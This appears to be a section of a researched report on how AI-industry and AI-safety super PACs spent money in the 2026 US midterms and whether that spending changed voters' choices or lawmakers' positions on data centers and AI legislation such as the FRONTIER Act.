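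The advertising figures come from AdImpact, cited in a memo from the advocacy group Climate Power that NJTODAY.NEWS summarized in *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The memo also cites a post-election Hart Research poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, after favoring neither party in August. Voters in the poll blamed data centers more than anything else for higher energy prices. Climate Power wants new data centers to run on clean energy, so it has an interest in this reading. Democrats were also winning nearly everywhere, so their lead on data centers does not show that the issue caused their victory.

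However, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that says the issue did matter, acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, for example, had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor but later sponsored a bill to protect households from paying for the grid upgrades they require. Democrats may also have used these ads most in districts that were hard to win.

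The two views are closer than the headlines suggest. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that AI was probably connected to issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. Someone angry about an electricity bill may blame a data center, tell a pollster that the cost of living is the top issue, and vote for a Democrat. Whether that counts as a vote about AI depends partly on how one defines it. But the evidence better fits Hashim's view that few people would have chosen a different candidate if AI had not been an issue. Democrats gained almost everywhere, and Republicans who disliked data centers mostly stayed with their party.

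Ohio's returns could test this more closely. Nearly 20 communities there voted on data centers on the same day that Husted lost his Senate seat to Sherrod Brown. If his vote share fell further below those of earlier Republican candidates in these communities than in similar towns nearby, data centers probably lost him votes. If the drop was about the same in both, voters who rejected data centers chose a senator for other reasons.

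## Did the spending change what lawmakers do?

A super PAC can lose races and still get the laws it wants if the winners fear its money or hope to benefit from it. By December 2026 there was little sign that AI money had moved lawmakers toward the industry's positions, but the Congress that will vote on most of the bills had not yet met.

### How the money could work

The most direct way to influence Congress is to change who holds a seat, but one seat rarely decides a bill. Before the Manhattan primary, Molly White told NPR that a single junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation in the next couple of years. She thought the super PACs were more interested in sending a message to other candidates, and expected the winning side to use its victories "as sort of a threat".

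A network that has spent $8 million against one legislator for writing an AI bill pays nothing more if that spending deters another legislator from writing one. Such deterrence is hard to observe because the bill is never written.

Money can also reward members who already agree with the donor, which White considers one purpose of spending modest sums on near-certain winners. It can get lawmakers to listen to the donor, too. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a bipartisan group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told NPR that this kind of spending helps determine "who is at the table" when Congress drafts a law.

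The companies already have lobbyists who can use that access. Issue One found that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. At that rate, they would spend more in two years than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole cycle, although most of them also lobby on many other issues. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million. If a bill changes in a company's favor, the company's lobbying is at least as plausible a cause as a super PAC's advertising.

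### What political scientists have found

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether PAC donations affect votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, the donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the intended effect. In their own analysis, they attributed members' votes almost entirely to party, the views of voters at home and the members' own beliefs. They also argued that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought policy, because federal policy is worth vastly more to them than the sums they donate.

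That research predates super PACs. A traditional PAC can give a candidate at most $10,000 across a primary and general election, while Leading the Future's network spent an average of about $500,000 on most of its candidates. Studies of donations also can't measure a member's fear of an attack that never happened.

Money may have more effect before a bill reaches a vote. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three bills in House committees. Members who already leaned toward the donors' position worked harder on the bill when they had received more money. Donations to likely opponents either made no difference to their effort or reduced it.

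The best evidence on access comes from an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's position. A super PAC probably gets at least as much attention, since it spends far more on a race and its spending appears in public filings within days.

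### The crypto precedent

In July 2025, eight months after the election in which Fairshake spent heavily, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law. By the following summer, according to CNBC, it had also made "significant progress" on a second bill that Coinbase and Ripple wanted, which would set broader rules for digital assets.

The spending may have contributed to this sequence, but other factors could also explain it. Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto, and his party won both chambers. The House had also passed a broad crypto bill in May 2024, with 71 Democrats in favor, before any of the members elected that November took office. Fairshake's later victories can't explain those votes, though some of the Democrats may have feared the group because it had already helped defeat Katie Porter.

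Sherrod Brown's defeat in the 2024 Senate race, for which Fairshake took credit, probably made little difference to the law. Republicans won 53 seats that year, so they would have taken control of the banking committee he chaired even if he had been re-elected.

Democratic votes mattered more because the stablecoin bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. It passed 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, including Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, whom Fairshake had supported. But Gallego had helped block the bill in May until its sponsors agreed to changes, so Fairshake's support had not guaranteed his vote.

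Lawmakers feared crypto money less after Brown's return to the Senate in November 2026. White argues that much of these groups' leverage came from lawmakers' belief that the groups usually win.

### Lawmakers and bills during the AI campaign

Politicians have good reason not to admit that money changed their minds, since it would look like corruption. Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon came closest to admitting this, but her reversal over Leading the Future's help concerned how she talked about the industry, not a vote.

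In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act a few months after Leading the Future launched. She may have worried about the group's money, but Trump had also just signed his order against state AI laws, and California had already enacted a milder law she could use as a model. According to Trahan, Hochul now wants to build on the act, so if Leading the Future did scare her, the effect lasted less than a year.

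The threat to Virginia's federal broadband money is a clearer case of pressure working, but it had nothing to do with super PACs.

In Congress, the main House proposal became stricter while the AI networks were spending. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them, especially as concern grew about powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable. That concern could explain the increase even if his network's advertising had no effect.

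The changes to the FRONTIER Act are better evidence for Carson's side. Representative Lori Trahan twice made concessions on overriding state laws after Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, advertised against it in her home state. Trahan attributes her latest revision to months of feedback from a broad coalition and to new risks from the technology. The Democrats' victory had also reduced her need to compromise with Republicans. Even if the advertisements influenced her, they were issue advocacy aimed at a sitting lawmaker, which a group can run without a super PAC.

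### Members' positions and the money

In September 2026, Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Scores were mixed within both parties, except on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Rouhandeh compared some of the scores with campaign spending through late October. Groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans, the party friendlier to data centers, and $11 million on Democrats.

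Individual scores don't reliably predict who got help. Ritchie Torres, the only sitting Democrat with more than $1 million in support from pro-AI groups, scored 3.4. Jon Husted of Ohio, whom AI-skeptic groups spent the most to defeat, scored 3.2. That difference is too small to explain why the industry supported Torres while its critics tried to defeat Husted. Husted was a Republican in a close Senate race, which probably mattered more.

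Husted had also moved toward the skeptics on data centers, but they still attacked him. Other Republicans could conclude that changing their position on AI would not protect them from attacks, which would make the skeptics' threats less effective. Darline Graham, the candidate who got the most help from the industry, had been in the Senate too briefly to receive a score.

Even a close match between scores and money would not show that the money changed anyone's mind, because both networks look for candidates who already agree with them. Newsweek's scores also come from a single point late in the campaign. To find out whether members changed their positions, researchers would have to score them before and after the spending and compare them with similar members who got no help.

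### What the new Congress plans

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats were on track for at least 54 Senate seats, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), and Hashim thought they might reach 56. To pass a bill over a filibuster, they would need four to six Republicans to reach 60 votes, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

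Trahan wants to start with her revised FRONTIER Act. It would give independent evaluators a permanent presence inside the largest AI labs and require developers to report near misses as well as incidents. If a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk, the government could order a specific fix or pause a model. Trahan writes that the requirements in her summer version were once the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress and are now "table stakes".

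Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass within the first few months of 2027, partly because he thinks members will fear the industry's super PACs less after the PACs' losses, while safety groups "won big". That overstates the safety groups' success, since several of Public First's candidates also lost. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and colleagues predicted that Democrats would probably fracture over AI because very different kinds of Democrats had won. Such a split would make Hashim's timetable hard to meet.

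Congressional committees can pressure companies without passing a law. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House oversight committee, responded to the election by saying "Lawyer up". Morrison Foerster expects investigations in both chambers to cover AI and data centers, with subpoenas likely early in the year. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and to check that any voluntary commitments match what they are telling Congress and regulators.

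The chipmaker Nvidia will be an early target of congressional investigation. After it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in late November, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants answers about its compliance with export controls, and several Republicans have also demanded explanations. Nvidia is not a known donor to either AI network, so its case is a poor test of whether election spending protects a company from Congress.

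Committees will fill their seats in January, so it is too early to know where newly elected members will sit. Two members whom Public First supported already hold useful positions. Valerie Foushee serves on the House science committee and co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission with Ted Lieu. Pete Ricketts serves on the Senate banking committee, which oversees export controls and crypto. White reports that the crypto industry supported him because of this seat. He may lose it, because Republicans will have fewer places on committees.

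### The networks after 2026

Stan reported that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, and the network has said it will keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Josh Vlasto told CNBC in July that Congress should act urgently while AI was still in its "early innings". Democrats may now act as quickly as he wanted, but their rules would probably be stricter than the network had in mind.

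Public First could lose Carson, its best-known leader. He is likely to run for president in 2028, with encouragement from like-minded donor groups, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). A federal candidate may not control a group that raises unlimited money. The ban also covers groups the candidate established, so handing Jobs and Democracy to someone else might not be enough to comply.

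Politicians may also have become more nervous about taking the industry's help. Gage notes that all 11 candidates opposed by two anti-industry committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost. Most of Guardrails Alliance's known targets were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, which helps explain the record, but candidates offered the industry's help may overlook that.

Hashim expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting Congress or a possible Democratic president after 2028. If they do, the election would have influenced the donors more than their spending influenced lawmakers.

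### Votes that would test each side's claims

A vote on whether to turn the FRONTIER Act's floor back into a ceiling on state laws would be a good test of Leading the Future's influence. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", so most Republicans would probably support a ceiling regardless of who paid for their advertising. Democratic votes would be more informative. If Torres, Jared Moskowitz and others the network supported back a ceiling more often than Democrats with similar records who got no help, the spending may have influenced their votes. If the two groups vote alike, the network probably gained little from it beyond goodwill.

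Republican votes are the most useful evidence of Public First's influence. Ricketts wanted to restrict chip exports before the network supported him, so another vote for export controls wouldn't show that its support had changed his position. A vote for mandatory safety rules over Trump's objections would be much better evidence that the network can give Republicans political cover.

If the spending deters lawmakers, the effect should be visible earlier, in who agrees to sponsor a strict AI bill. About a third of the Senate is up for election in 2028, while most senators elected this November will not face voters until 2032. Since most voters want stronger AI rules, an approaching election should make senators more willing to sponsor them. If senators up in 2028 are instead less willing than colleagues who share their views but have six years left, fear of the industry's money would be a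 likely reason.
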